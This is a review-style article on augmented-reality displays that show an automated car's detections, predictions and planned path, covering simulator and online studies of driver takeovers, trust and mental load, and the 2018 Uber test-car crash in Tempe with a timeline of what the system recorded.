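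### Boxes raised awareness ratings, and paths raised trust

After each event, drivers rated their situation awareness, their trust in the automation and how safe they had felt. Compared with no overlay, the ratings differed as follows:

| Display | Situation awareness (ratings up to 7) | Trust (ratings from 0 to 91) |
|---|---|---|
| Detections | 0.61 points higher | No significant difference |
| Planned path | No significant difference | 15.5 points higher |
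| Both | No significant difference | 20.8 points higher |

Drivers who saw only the boxes also rated their awareness 0.45 points higher than drivers who saw the boxes and the path. Ratings for the combined display were only about 0.16 points higher than for no overlay. Wang and colleagues suspect overload or visual interference, which fits Rezvani and colleagues' earlier finding that adding a confidence face to a hazard icon made the display worse. With twelve drivers per display, a few low ratings could also have produced the gap by chance.

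Drivers who saw the planned path trusted the automation more than drivers who saw nothing, even though the path had just shown the car driving into a pedestrian or another car. They gave these ratings just after the car had failed to react to a hazard, so a display that improved trust calibration should have lowered their trust. They may have been rating the system over the whole drive, during which the path was mostly right. Wang and colleagues present the higher trust as an advantage of showing the car's intentions.

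The display had no significant main effect on whether drivers took over (p = 0.2), but lighting and hazard visibility had large effects. The estimated odds of a takeover were about 15 times lower at night than by day, and about nine times higher for visible hazards than for hidden ones. At that day-to-night ratio, a driver who takes over 95% of the time by day (odds of 19 to 1) would take over about 56% of the time at night. Drivers also took over 0.59 seconds later at night, and 1.06 seconds earlier when the hazard was visible.

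Lighting and visibility affect whether a driver can compare the display with the road. Boxes and paths should help most with visible hazards in daylight and hardly at all with a pedestrian behind an advertising board. Wang and colleagues had too few drivers to test whether the display's effect varied with lighting or visibility. Their average includes hidden hazards, so it could obscure a useful effect on visible ones.

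The experiment could also have missed a worthwhile effect across all hazards. The researchers calculated that it had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the display. If the boxes raised the success rate from 80% to 90%, halving the failures, drivers would take over successfully in about 65 of the 72 events with boxes, compared with 58 of 72 without them. Even a test that generously treated every event as independent would give a p-value of about 0.1 for that difference.

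Wang and colleagues contradict themselves about whether drivers were more aware at night. In their results, drivers rated their awareness 0.25 points lower at night, but the discussion and conclusion describe it as higher and base a "night-time vigilance effect" on this. Drivers may have been more on edge at night, since electrodes showed that they were more likely to tense a hand or leg muscle. But they also took over later and less often, which suggests that they had trouble seeing the hazards.

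### Did better awareness lead to more takeovers?

Wang and colleagues conclude from a path analysis that the displays help mainly by raising situation awareness. The analysis splits a display's effect on takeovers into an indirect part, through awareness, and a direct part that covers everything else. The indirect part is the effect of the display on awareness multiplied by the effect of awareness on takeovers. For the boxes, this is 0.840 × 0.512, or about 0.43. The units are those of an underlying tendency to take over, not percentage points.

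All three indirect effects on takeover success were statistically significant, and none of the direct effects were. But a driver's safety depends on the sum of the two, which the researchers do not report:

| Compared with no overlay | Through awareness | Direct | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detections | 0.431 | 0.009 | 0.440 |
| Planned path | 0.327 | −0.342 | −0.015 |
| Both | 0.209 | −0.018 | 0.191 |

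For the planned path, the benefit through awareness and the direct harm cancel out. For the boxes, the two effects add up to roughly the difference between an 80% and a 90% success rate. An improvement that size would be valuable, but the 95% confidence interval for each direct effect extends more than 0.6 in either direction, so the data are compatible with a larger benefit or with none.

The finding that the display had no main effect has a related weakness, because the regression also included rated awareness. If the display worked only through awareness, controlling for awareness would remove its effect. A simple comparison of takeover rates between the four displays would answer the practical question better, but the paper doesn't include one.

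A more serious problem is that drivers rated their awareness after they had either taken over or failed to. Somebody who has just braked for a pedestrian is more likely to feel that they had the situation under control than somebody who has just watched the car drive on. Taking over successfully would then raise the awareness rating, rather than awareness helping drivers take over. Randomly assigning drivers to displays doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't randomly assign their level of awareness.

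Drivers who reported feeling safer were also more likely to have taken over (p = 0.004). If the feeling of safety had come first, these drivers should have been less likely to take over, since a driver who feels safe has less reason to grab the wheel. The result makes more sense if drivers felt safer because they had just prevented a crash. Awareness ratings from the same questionnaire could have risen for the same reason.

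Hindsight can't explain the whole 0.61-point increase in the average awareness rating, however. Suppose drivers rate their awareness 1.5 points higher after a success than after a failure, whatever they noticed. For hindsight alone to produce the increase, the boxes would have had to raise the success rate by about 41 percentage points, which they clearly didn't. So the boxes probably did make drivers feel better informed. But Colley and colleagues' online study found that people can give higher ratings without knowing more about the road, and the same could be true here.

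Hindsight can't distort brain recordings made during the event. Wang and colleagues found that drivers with higher awareness ratings had weaker alpha waves over the back of the head during the event, which researchers associate with visual attention. This suggests that the ratings partly reflect attention at the time. But the relation was weak, and the model explained only about 5% of the variation. The researchers also tested models in which the display affected awareness, which in turn affected brain activity, but rejected them because they fitted the data badly.

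The results for lead time are weaker still. Only the boxes had a clearly significant indirect effect, of 0.17. If the unit is seconds, as seems likely from the size of the figures, that is about 2.4 metres of travel at 50 km/h. When the direct effects are added, the combined display moves into first place, with an estimated gain of 0.45, although it did least for awareness. Wang and colleagues describe the model's overall fit as good, but its ratio of chi-square to degrees of freedom is 3.88, above their own limit of 3.

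The analyses also differ on which displays raise awareness. In the regression, only the boxes raised it significantly. In the path analysis of takeover success, all three displays did. In the path analysis of lead time, the boxes and the planned path did, but the combination didn't. The conclusion that boxes improve awareness while planned paths improve only trust matches the regression but contradicts both path analyses.

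To establish the order, researchers would have to measure awareness before the outcome. They could freeze the simulation when the pedestrian comes into view and ask the driver whether the car has detected her, or use an eye tracker to record when the driver first looks at her. The paper acknowledges that knowing the outcome can influence the ratings.

### Seventy events are unaccounted for

Forty-eight drivers each faced six failures, for a total of 288 events, but the results table covers only 218, of which 186 ended in a takeover and 32 did not. Wang and colleagues do not explain why the other 70 are missing. The table's counts of muscle activity also add up to 218, so the table may include only events with usable electrode recordings. Some of the missing events may also have been early takeovers, since the researchers classed any takeover outside the ten-second window as an error.

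The regressions don't seem to use the same 218 events. Several have between 235 and 239 residual degrees of freedom, and a regression can't have more residual degrees of freedom than observations. These values fit an analysis of nearly all 288 events, because subtracting one for each of the 48 drivers leaves 240.

The 70 missing events are enough to affect the results. The true success rate was 89% if drivers took over in all of them and 65% if they took over in none. The comparison between displays could also change if more events were missing for one display than for another. For example, if the missing events were takeovers by drivers who spotted the mistake early, the table would leave out the cases in which the display worked best.

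### A planned path in front of the driver

The best evidence that showing drivers the planned path can prevent crashes comes from an older experiment in Toyota's driving simulator. Ono, Sasaki and colleagues (2019), in *Improvement of driver active interventions during automated driving by displaying trajectory pointers*, recruited 48 Toyota employees and analysed data from 44. The automation was Level 2, and drivers had to keep their hands off the wheel, watch the traffic and take over if necessary.

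One group had a head-up display with three markers showing where the car would be in its lane after one, two and three seconds. The other group saw an arrow only when the car was about to change its trajectory. Both displays added a yellow triangle when the system detected an obstacle. The car avoided one obstacle by itself, but after about 20 minutes of driving, the system failed to detect another.

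Nineteen of the 21 drivers with the constant markers avoided the obstacle, compared with 13 of the 23 with the occasional arrow, a statistically significant difference. Drivers with the markers also put their hands on the wheel earlier (4.0 seconds before the collision, compared with 2.2) and started steering earlier (3.1 seconds before, compared with 2.0).

No triangle appeared for either group, so both had the same clue that the system had missed the hazard. Ten of the 23 drivers with the arrow still crashed. Ono and colleagues argue that the markers made the failure easier to recognise because they showed that the car was not going around the object. This supports the idea that a path into an obstacle is easier to notice than a missing symbol. But every group had a display, so the experiment doesn't show how many drivers would have crashed without one.

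*Projecting the planned trajectory of a Level-2 automated vehicle in the windshield* (Jung, Labriola and Baek, 2023) examines how such a projection affects takeovers in silent failures. *Walking the Line*, an abstract from Jung's group that appears to describe the same work, reports that people supervised a simulated car with or without an augmented-reality view of its planned route, and that the car could drive into something without ever asking them to take over. Wang and colleagues report that the projection improved drivers' responses but consider the hazards relatively simple.

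The path may also influence which way drivers swerve. In a later abstract, *GPS Effect on a Take-Over Response from a Level-2 Automated Vehicle*, Jung's group predicts that drivers who have to avoid a crash at a T-junction will steer in the direction of the displayed route. If so, a path could alert drivers to the failure and then lead them to the wrong side of the obstacle. The abstract predates the results, so this is only a hypothesis.

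*Augmented Reality Head-Up Display* (Feierle, Schlichtherle and Bengler, 2022) reports a Technical University of Munich study of 52 people in a simulated Level 2 car in a city. Each experienced two malfunctions without a takeover request, one in the car's speed or distance control and one in its steering. Drivers with an augmented-reality head-up display took over significantly sooner than drivers with the baseline display, and fewer of them crashed. They also spent less time looking at the instrument cluster. But so many drivers crashed with either display that the researchers call for a fallback in the car itself.

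Among the drivers who avoided a crash, takeover quality was the same in both groups. This comparison may hide a benefit of the overlay. If the overlay prevented some crashes, the drivers it helped were probably the slowest or least skilled, and including them would lower their group's average.

### Judging a path in a photograph

Swain, Kaye and Rakotonirainy (2023), in *Is my AV crashing?*, tested whether people can tell from the planned path that the car is about to make a mistake. Online, 394 people in Australia looked at photographs of traffic with a coloured path drawn on the road. Green meant that the car would maintain its speed or accelerate, yellow that it would cruise, and red that it would brake. Some paths were safe and others led to a crash, and participants said whether the driver should intervene. The researchers call the car Level 3, but they told participants that the driver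 must pay attention, which is closer to Level 2.

Participants answered correctly 87% of the time. That figure may include the practice trials, because the 3,151 answers come to eight per person and the paper describes six photographs and two practice trials. If it does, and everybody got the practice trials right, accuracy on the six photographs was about 83%.

Either figure shows that most people understood the path once the researchers had explained it, but not that the path would help a driver. The study had no comparison group without the path, and nobody had to take over a moving car. If safe and unsafe paths were equally common, participants would have been right half the time by guessing. They took 4.75 seconds on average to respond to an unsafe path, including the time to move the cursor and click. At 50 km/h, a car travels 66 metres in that time, about as far as the path reached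 in Wang and colleagues' simulator.

People were faster when the path was unsafe, but they also made more mistakes. Their errors were therefore more often the dangerous kind, not intervening when the car was failing.

Half of the photographs also had boxes around other road users, but the boxes made no difference to accuracy, speed or trust. This is consistent with the higher awareness ratings in the later simulator experiment, because the boxes in the photographs were the same whether the path was safe or not, and so never revealed a mistake. Swain and colleagues suggested that future experiments leave out the box around a road user the car had missed, and Wang and colleagues later did this.

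### Where the experiments disagree

| Study | What drivers faced | Result for the display |
|---|---|---|
| Ono and colleagues, Level 2 simulator | One undetected obstacle | 19 of 21 avoided it, against 13 of 23 with occasional arrows |
| Feierle and colleagues, Level 2 simulator | Two malfunctions | Faster takeovers and fewer crashes, but many crashes with either display |
| Jung and colleagues, Level 2 simulator | Silent failures | Better takeover responses |
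| Swain and colleagues, online, described as Level 3 | Photographs with safe and unsafe paths | 87% correct judgements, no takeovers |
| Wang and colleagues, Level 2 simulator | Six silent failures | No clear effect on takeovers |

The three earlier simulator experiments found better performance, but the newest and most detailed one did not. Differences in method could explain much of this disagreement. In Toyota's simulator, the failure came as a surprise after 20 minutes, and more than four in ten drivers with the weaker display crashed, so there was plenty of room for improvement. Wang and colleagues' drivers had already experienced one silent failure in a practice drive and then had six more. They were probably watching for the next one, and they took over in about 85% of the reported events.

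Drivers in the later experiment also faced darkness and hidden hazards. If showing the planned path helps only when the driver can see the hazard it runs into, including these conditions would weaken its average effect. That explanation fits all four simulator experiments, but none of them tested it.

The studies also measured success differently. Toyota's researchers counted collisions, so a driver who touched the brake only at the last moment would have failed, while the later experiment would have counted that response as a success. If showing the planned path mainly makes drivers act a second earlier, it could prevent crashes without raising the number of drivers who eventually respond.

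The studies also differed on trust. In the photograph study, trust ratings averaged 5.5 out of 7 when the path was safe and 2.2 when it was not, as they should if trust is well calibrated. In the two simulator studies that measured trust, it was higher with the Munich overlay and with the planned path, even though the car had failed. People looking at a photograph judged a single manoeuvre with the planned path drawn on the road, whereas a driver who has seen the path be right for most of a journey may still trust it when it is wrong.

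Failures would be much rarer on real roads than in any of these experiments, and drivers' attention fades over time. Swain and colleagues cite a study by Greenlee and colleagues in which 22 people supervised a simulated automated car for 40 minutes, and their hazard detection fell by more than 30%. A path on the windshield might slow this decline by giving drivers something to check, or drivers might stop noticing it. Ono and colleagues say it is still unknown whether their result would last once drivers were fully used to the markers.

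A driver who does keep checking may also intervene when the car is right, for example by braking hard because a path appears to touch a parked van. Toyota's researchers cite an earlier study, run on a simple desktop simulator, in which showing the car's future position reduced unnecessary interventions. Wang and colleagues recorded takeovers outside the failure windows as errors but don't report the number for each display, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the boxes and paths made drivers better at judging when to intervene or just quicker to brake.

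## Showing all that the car detects, predicts and plans during the drive

In the silent-failure experiments, the displays showed the car's detections, its planned path, or both. A car could also show where it expects other road users to go, and keep all this on the windshield for the whole drive. The driver could then prepare for a takeover by glancing up occasionally, but the windshield would be crowded for hours.

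A group at Ulm University in Germany has tested such displays in a series of studies. In the ones described here, people watched drives on a computer and filled in questionnaires. Nobody took over a car, so the results concern trust, mental load and how aware people thought they were.

### Three layers on one windshield

The Ulm researchers separate the layers by the stages of the driving software. Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust*, added them to a video that simulated an augmented-reality windshield:

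| Layer | What people saw | How the researchers produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Pedestrians and cyclists coloured red, other vehicles blue, signposts yellow | A neural network that assigns every pixel of the image to a class |
| Prediction of others' movements | A circle above each person (dark blue for crossing, light blue for staying on the pavement, yellow for unclear) and arrows in front of other vehicles | A second neural network for people, drawing by hand for vehicles |
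| The car's own plan | The same kind of arrows in front of the car | Drawing by hand |

A pedestrian at the kerb appeared in red once the software detected her, with a dark blue circle if it expected her to cross. Arrows showed paths in colours from blue to pink, and a bluer arrow meant a more certain path.

The detection layer shows uncertainty without a separate gauge. An object's colour flickers if the network briefly loses it, and an object the network misses stays uncoloured. Unlike a heartbeat or a frowning face, the colours show viewers which object the software has trouble with. But the researchers drew the planned path in a video editor, so the path layer could not reveal the mistakes of real planning software.

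The video showed a drive through the busy centre of Ulm, filmed from the passenger seat. The researchers made eight versions, one for every combination of layers, from none to all three. Each of 216 people in the United States watched one version and imagined sitting in a highly automated car. Only about 27 people saw each version, but each layer appeared in half of the versions, so the researchers could compare roughly 108 people who saw a layer with 108 who did not. They suggest such displays for automation Levels 3 to 5.

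### Which layers changed trust and mental load

In 2023, Colley and colleagues compared ways to draw the predictions and the planned path, again for a highly automated car. In the first of two online studies, 280 people each watched a two-minute drive through a simulated city. Twelve versions showed the paths as a line, a double line or a cone, with or without colour and fading to indicate falling certainty. A thirteenth showed no paths.

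In the second study, 238 people watched almost seven minutes of real driving. This time, working prediction and planning software calculated the paths from the test car's camera, radar and lidar data. A person drove the car and the researchers ran the software afterwards, so the planned path showed what the software would have done. The researchers believe this differed only slightly from the actual drive.

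Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2024), in *Visualizing imperfect situation detection and prediction in automated vehicles*, showed the 2022 video to 76 new participants, once without graphics and once with all three layers. In a second experiment, 22 people, most of them students, each uploaded a video of a situation they thought would be hard for an automated car. Some filmed as passengers and others from the pavement. A website then added the coloured detections and the circles above pedestrians, but not the arrows for other vehicles or the planned path. The paper is about Level 4 and 5 cars, which would not rely on the driver to take over.

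| Study | Comparison | Trust (1 to 5) | Mental load (1 to 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, 216 people | Without and with detections | No significant change | No significant change |
| 2022, 216 people | Without and with predictions | No significant change | Rose from 9.89 to 12.40 |
| 2022, 216 people | Without and with the planned path | Fell from 3.54 to 3.11 | No significant change |
| 2023, 280 people | No paths and twelve ways of drawing them | No significant change | No significant change |
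| 2023, 238 people | Without and with the planned path | Rose from 3.41 to 3.71 | No significant change |
| 2024, 76 people | No graphics and all three layers | 3.07 and 3.22, not significant | Rose from 9.54 to 12.03 |
| 2024, 22 people | No graphics and detections with pedestrian predictions | 3.11 and 3.09, not significant | 11.82 and 13.14, not significant |

Only showing the planned path raised trust in any study. It lowered trust by about 0.4 standard deviations in the 2022 study and raised it by about 0.3 in the 2023 study, both fairly small changes. The later study used paths from real software and a drive through a calmer town. Its researchers also told participants beforehand what the colours meant, whereas the introduction quoted in the 2022 paper does not explain them. Any of these differences could have affected the results, but none of the studies tested them separately.

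A 2026 paper by the group that ran the 2022 study cites it as evidence that showing the planned path increases trust, but the study found the opposite. Jansen and colleagues report the result correctly.

The predictions appear to be the layer that increases mental load. They raised it by 2.5 points in the 2022 study, and all three layers together raised it by the same amount in the replication. People who saw predictions in 2022 also rated the display as more cluttered (4.16 out of 7, compared with 2.53 without them). Colley and colleagues suggest that viewers spent effort comparing each predicted movement with what they expected the pedestrian to do.

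Jansen and colleagues instead call the planned path the "tipping point", because load rose significantly in their experiment with the path but not in the one without it. But the experiment without the path also left out the arrows in front of other vehicles, and with 22 people it could easily have missed a real increase. The planned path had no significant effect on load in the 2022 study, so the other vehicles' arrows are a more likely cause.

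Showing predictions doesn't always add to mental load. The 238 people who watched real driving in 2023 reported no significant change in load when the display included predictions. Those predictions covered only vehicles and showed only the most probable path for each, and the streets were less crowded. The number of symbols may therefore matter more than whether they show predictions.

The recommendation in the 2022 paper doesn't follow from these results. Colley and colleagues favour showing all three layers, with the option to switch them off, and write in their discussion that they found no significant negative impacts of additional information. But in the larger comparisons, with half of the participants on each side, predictions raised mental load and the planned path lowered trust, although no two of the eight versions differed significantly on either measure.

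Some of the other findings in that paper may be due to chance. The researchers analysed about 30 ratings, and for each one they tested the three layers and the four ways of combining them. That makes about 210 tests, of which around ten would be significant at the usual 5% threshold even if the graphics had no effect. The results for trust and mental load are less likely to be due to chance (both p = 0.001). People also rated the car's steering worse when they saw predictions, although everybody watched the same drive, but this result is more doubtful (p = 0.03). If the effect is real, people who noticed wrong predictions marked down the whole car.

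The abstract of the 2023 paper also overstates the results. It says that colour conveys uncertainty best, but the first study found no clearly best method, and the researchers chose a coloured line partly because of earlier work. It also says that showing other vehicles' predicted paths improved perceived safety, but the differences in the second study were not statistically significant (p = 0.05).

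### Did people trust the car too much?

In a 2022 study by Colley and colleagues, people who saw no graphics trusted the car about as much as those who did, and often rated its abilities higher. The researchers suggested that people might already have known roughly what such cars can do, or might have relied on a system they did not understand. Participants reported only medium interest in automated cars, so the researchers thought it unlikely that they knew much about them and concluded that they trusted the car too much.

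This is a weak basis for the conclusion, because interest does not imply knowledge and average trust without the planned path was only about half a point above the middle of the scale. We can't tell whether that was too high, since the car in the video had no measured reliability. The 2023 paper acknowledges that a real test of trust calibration would have to compare systems of different, known ability.

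The results also don't fit this explanation well. If people lost trust because they saw the software's mistakes, the layers that came from real neural networks should have lowered it most. Instead, trust fell when people saw the planned path, which the researchers had drawn by hand. The change of colour along the path may also have made people doubt the car. In 2023, one participant said that the uncertainty colours on the planned path made them doubt whether the car could drive.

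Two years later, Jansen and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion from similar data. The graphics left people's trust unchanged, which the researchers took as a sign that it had already been appropriate. Yet the 22 people who uploaded videos had seen many errors. The software marked rubbish containers as cars, posts as pedestrians, and pictures of people on a passing bus as real people, and it missed some cars. Participants lowered their rating of how well the car recognised signposts from 5.14 to 3.68 out of 7, but their trust hardly changed.

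People can therefore notice specific mistakes without trusting the system less. Similarly, in the 2026 comparison of detections and planned paths, drivers trusted the car more when it showed a path that had just led into a hazard. Colley and colleagues also cite Kraus and colleagues, who found that a very transparent system can prevent trust from falling after a malfunction. Carmakers may welcome that, but if the malfunction is likely to happen again, a driver whose trust hasn't fallen is less prepared for it.

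### Awareness on a questionnaire and on the road

The Ulm group measured situation awareness with the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, a questionnaire in which people rate how demanding the situation was, how much attention they had available and how well they understood it. The score is attention plus understanding, minus demand. A display can therefore improve someone's understanding without changing the score if it also makes the situation more demanding by the same amount.

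Something like this may have happened in 2022. Showing predictions raised the demand score from 13.76 to 15.14, and no layer significantly changed awareness overall. The 76 people in the replication had slightly but not significantly higher awareness scores with all the graphics (22.49 compared with 20.55). Only the 22 people who rated their own videos had a clear gain, from 16.36 to 20.32.

Even that gain is weak evidence that they would have been ready to drive. Jansen and colleagues explain that the score partly reflects how much information people received, so adding information can raise it directly. Each of these people had also chosen the video, so they already knew it, and they could study the graphics without having to steer afterwards.

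Two studies from other groups had mixed results. In 2018, Lindemann and colleagues tested an explanatory windshield display for highly automated driving. It highlighted possible threats such as pedestrians and put coloured cubes above other vehicles, green for safe behaviour and yellow for unusual or dangerous behaviour. According to Colley and colleagues, people had better situation awareness with this display than with speed and navigation information alone, in both good and poor visibility. With the cubes, viewers did not have to judge each vehicle's behaviour from a set of arrows.

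In 2021, Currano and colleagues compared an automated car with no head-up display, one with a simple display that highlighted pedestrians and signs, and one with a display that also showed the speed, the battery level and an animation of the car scanning its surroundings. According to Jansen and colleagues, the display's effect depended on how busy the scene was and on people's self-reported driving style, such as careful, anxious or risky. Currano and colleagues concluded that the display should adapt to both.

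A single awareness score can hide opposite effects even within one scene. For example, a display might make a driver more aware of a car it highlights but less aware of a cyclist it misses. The two changes could cancel out in the score, even though the driver is now more likely to hit the cyclist. To detect such effects, researchers have to ask drivers about each road user separately and compare their awareness of those the display highlighted with their awareness of those it didn't.

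The Ulm researchers and the silent-failure researchers also have different reasons for wanting people to have good awareness. Colley and colleagues expected people with good awareness to be less inclined to take over, and so to keep the benefits of automation. That makes sense in a Level 4 car that drives well, but the driver of a Level 2 car that has overlooked a pedestrian has to be more inclined to take over.

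### A display tuned by an optimisation algorithm

If the best display depends on the person, drivers could adjust it themselves, but they would have many settings to try and may not know which ones suit them. Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to search for the settings in *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*. The simulated car was at Level 4, and its windshield could show the three layers from the earlier studies, as well as cars hidden behind buildings, the area covered by data from connected vehicles, and the car's own status. Sixteen settings controlled which of these appeared and their size and transparency.

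The method is called multi-objective Bayesian optimisation. *Improving External Communication of Automated Vehicles Using Bayesian Optimization* (2025) describes its use with 37 people for displays that tell pedestrians a car is stopping. Starting from nothing, the search on the first day of the 2026 study went like this:

1. The program chose a design at random, for example with faint detections and no planned path.
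2. The participant watched a 33-second drive with this design and rated trust, predictability, perceived safety, mental load, usefulness and appearance.
3. After five random designs, the program used the ratings to estimate how the same person would rate designs they had not yet seen. In standard Bayesian optimisation, a statistical model also estimates how far off each of these guesses could be.
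4. The program chose the next design by weighing high expected ratings against the chance of learning something from an unfamiliar design.
5. The participant rated that design, the program updated its estimates, and the two repeated this for ten rounds.

One design is rarely best on several goals at once. Suppose that one design scores 4.5 for trust and 8 for mental load, and another scores 4.0 for trust and 5 for load. Each is better on one measure, so the algorithm keeps both. It can discard a third design that scores 3.9 for trust and 9 for load, because both of the others have higher trust and lower load. The remaining designs form the Pareto front, which the search tries to push towards higher trust and lower load.

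Some of the 74 participants began the search with a design averaged from those of eight experts instead of a random design, and others began with one they had made themselves. Two other groups used the expert design or their own without optimisation on the first day, and one group saw no graphics. On the second and third days, a random half of those who had graphics kept their first-day design, while the algorithm adjusted the design once a day for the other half. Everyone watched a three-minute drive each day.

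People's liking for a fixed design did not last. Ratings of its appearance and usefulness fell over the three days, although perceived safety stayed about level. Where the algorithm kept adjusting the design, the ratings improved:

| Rating with continued optimisation | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental load (1 to 20, lower is better) | 7.3 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
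| Perceived safety (−3 to 3) | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.9 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Appearance (1 to 7) | 5.8 | 5.9 | 6.2 |

The algorithm may explain only part of the improvement. It made just one adjustment between one day's ratings and the next, which gave it little chance to search among sixteen settings. People may instead have liked the novelty or got used to the task. Colley and colleagues describe the early improvements in mental load, perceived safety and usefulness as resembling a novelty effect, and mental load fell from the first day to the second across both halves of the sample.

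The two halves may also have differed from the start. On the first day, before the researchers treated the halves differently, mental load was already lower among people whose optimisation would continue. The gap in trust between the halves did not change significantly from day to day, so the experiment doesn't show that continued optimisation widened it. There were also only about seven people in each of the eleven combinations of starting method and later treatment.

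Starting the search from an expert's design did not improve the results. Only the search that began at random clearly beat the unoptimised designs, for example on trust and perceived safety. But its participants had 15 rounds on the first day, while the others had ten, so they had more practice and more chances to influence the display. Final designs still differed from person to person, although the researchers consider this finding preliminary because some records of the settings were incomplete.

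A larger problem for takeovers is that the algorithm searches for designs that people trust more, whether or not the car is trustworthy. For example, detections may flicker because the software keeps losing track of cyclists. If the flickering worries drivers, the algorithm may learn to fade the detections out, which would improve the ratings but remove the clue that something was wrong. Colley and colleagues did not measure takeovers or test awareness objectively, and they warn that the changes to the display could affect how people monitor the car.

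### When the display itself distracts

One of the 22 people who uploaded videos felt distracted by the flashing and noticed some cars and pedestrians a little later because of it, a problem that a takeover display should avoid. In the replication, one person found that the flickering made it hard to understand what was what, and another said that the graphics made the car look like a computer game. A thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden likewise attributed a lack of improvement to a distracting display.

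These are individual impressions, and continuous displays don't always burden people. In an on-road study by Kim and colleagues, cited by Jansen and colleagues, such graphics improved trust and perceived safety without adding mental load. A higher load also doesn't always mean worse driving. In an experiment by Koo and colleagues with a semi-autonomous car, information about what the car was doing could overload people, but they drove most safely when they also received the reasons. Ratings of mental load therefore don't show whether a display makes takeovers worse.

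Software could easily reduce flicker by smoothing detections over several video frames. This may even correct some errors, because an object rarely vanishes for a tenth of a second. But if the driving software itself repeatedly fails to detect the object, a smoothed picture shows less accurately what that software detects. The Ulm researchers kept the flicker for that reason.

Another option is to show fewer layers. The Ulm results suggest leaving out the predictions first in busy streets, because they added most to the load and people thought less of the car when they saw them. The detections had few drawbacks and may be needed to make sense of the planned path. In 2022, people found the reasons for the car's behaviour less clear when they saw the path without detections, and clearer when they saw both, though this finding could be due to chance.

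Leaving out some objects also makes a display harder to check. If the car marks only the pedestrians it considers relevant, a driver who sees an unmarked pedestrian can't tell whether the car missed the person or detected them and expects no conflict. A designer can avoid this by dropping a whole layer rather than some of the objects in it.

A cue that the driver can feel avoids the visual clutter. Kunze and colleagues used a vibrating seat and a light strip to show uncertainty, which left people freer to watch the road. Vibration can prompt a driver to look up, and perhaps to a particular side, but it can't show that the car has recognised the van and missed the motorcycle next to it. It would work best as a signal to look at the road, with the car's detections displayed for the driver to check.

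The car could also ask the driver to approve a manoeuvre before it begins, such as moving out to overtake a truck. The driver would then have a reason to check the mirror when the planned path matters, and would not have to study the path for the rest of the journey. The weakness is automation bias, because a driver who was asked every two minutes and had found the car right every time would soon agree without looking. Approval also doesn't help with the worst silent failures. A car that has failed to detect a stationary truck doesn't plan a manoeuvre around it, so it doesn't ask for approval.

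## The operator's screen in the 2018 Uber test-car crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its software was driving. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but did not predict that she would cross the car's lane. The operator's job included watching a screen, and she initially told investigators that she had been doing so. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, described the crash in its *Preliminary Report* (2018) and, with several corrections, in its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

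The car was a modified Volvo XC90. Uber was aiming for Level 4 automation on mapped routes, but the unfinished system needed an operator's constant supervision, as a Level 2 system does.

### The tablet and the second operator

Uber had mounted a tablet in the centre of the dashboard, over Volvo's own screen. While the car was moving, the tablet showed the route and the car's progress along it. The reports don't mention it showing detected objects, predictions or a planned path.

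According to the preliminary report, the operator had to monitor diagnostic messages on this screen and tag events for later review. It does not list the messages, but the final report describes the tags. Operators could tag a mistake by the driving system, a problem with equipment in the car, or something unusual outside, such as a stopped school bus. Each tag took one or two taps, and Uber told operators to enter tags as soon as they safely could. After an operator took over, two icons appeared for ten seconds, one for a potentially hazardous situation and one for odd behaviour by the system.

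The operator also had to watch the road and intervene in an emergency. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* adds that Uber required operators to keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake pedal whenever the software was driving.

Until autumn 2017, two people shared this work. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road. The other sat beside them with a laptop, followed the car's path and tagged events. Uber then introduced the tablet and gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat. It told investigators that the tablet had made tagging simple enough for one person, and that the change let it run more test cars. The operator in the crash had begun her training as an event tagger and switched to the combined job in October 2017.

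Lina Karam, an engineering professor at Arizona State University, told the radio station KJZZ (2018) that these duties contradicted each other. She said Uber relied on the operator to be attentive but also required her to monitor data, which made her inattentive.

### What the system recorded

The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road from left to right, away from any crosswalk. The car was travelling in the right-hand lane at about 72 km/h (45 mph).

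The software predicted where an object would go from its type and its previous positions. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a lane would follow that lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical supplement to the investigation, explains that whenever the software changed an object's type, it stopped using the earlier positions. It therefore kept discarding the positions that showed the pedestrian moving sideways. The software also wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

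The first two columns below give the NTSB's record. The others cover what a faithful display of the system's detections, predictions and planned path would have shown, and whether a driver watching the road could have used it.

| Seconds before impact | What the system recorded | What a display would have shown | Use to an attentive driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects a "vehicle", with no predicted path | A vehicle to the left, clear of the planned path | Little, because the car is still leaving a bend |
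| 5.2 | Lidar detects an unknown, stationary object | An unidentified object to the left | Little, for the same reason |
| 4.2 | Stationary vehicle | A stopped vehicle to the left | Little, for the same reason |
| 3.9 | Vehicle travelling along the left lane | A vehicle with an arrow along its lane | Useful, because the driver can see a person walking across |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Type switches between vehicle and unknown object | Changing labels and an arrow that comes and goes | Useful as a sign of confusion, if the driver has time to interpret it |
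| 2.6 | Stationary bicycle | A stopped bicycle in the left lane | Some, because she is still walking |
| 2.5 | Bicycle travelling along the left lane | A bicycle with an arrow along its lane | Some, but little time remains |
| 1.5 | Unknown, stationary object partly in the car's lane | A planned path that bends round it to the right | Possibly harmful, because the car seems to be coping |
| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's lane, with no room left to steer round it | A bicycle in the car's way | Almost none, because the driver must already be braking |
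| 0.2 | Alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown | A slower path that still reaches her | None |

The operator took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 63 km/h (39 mph), and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

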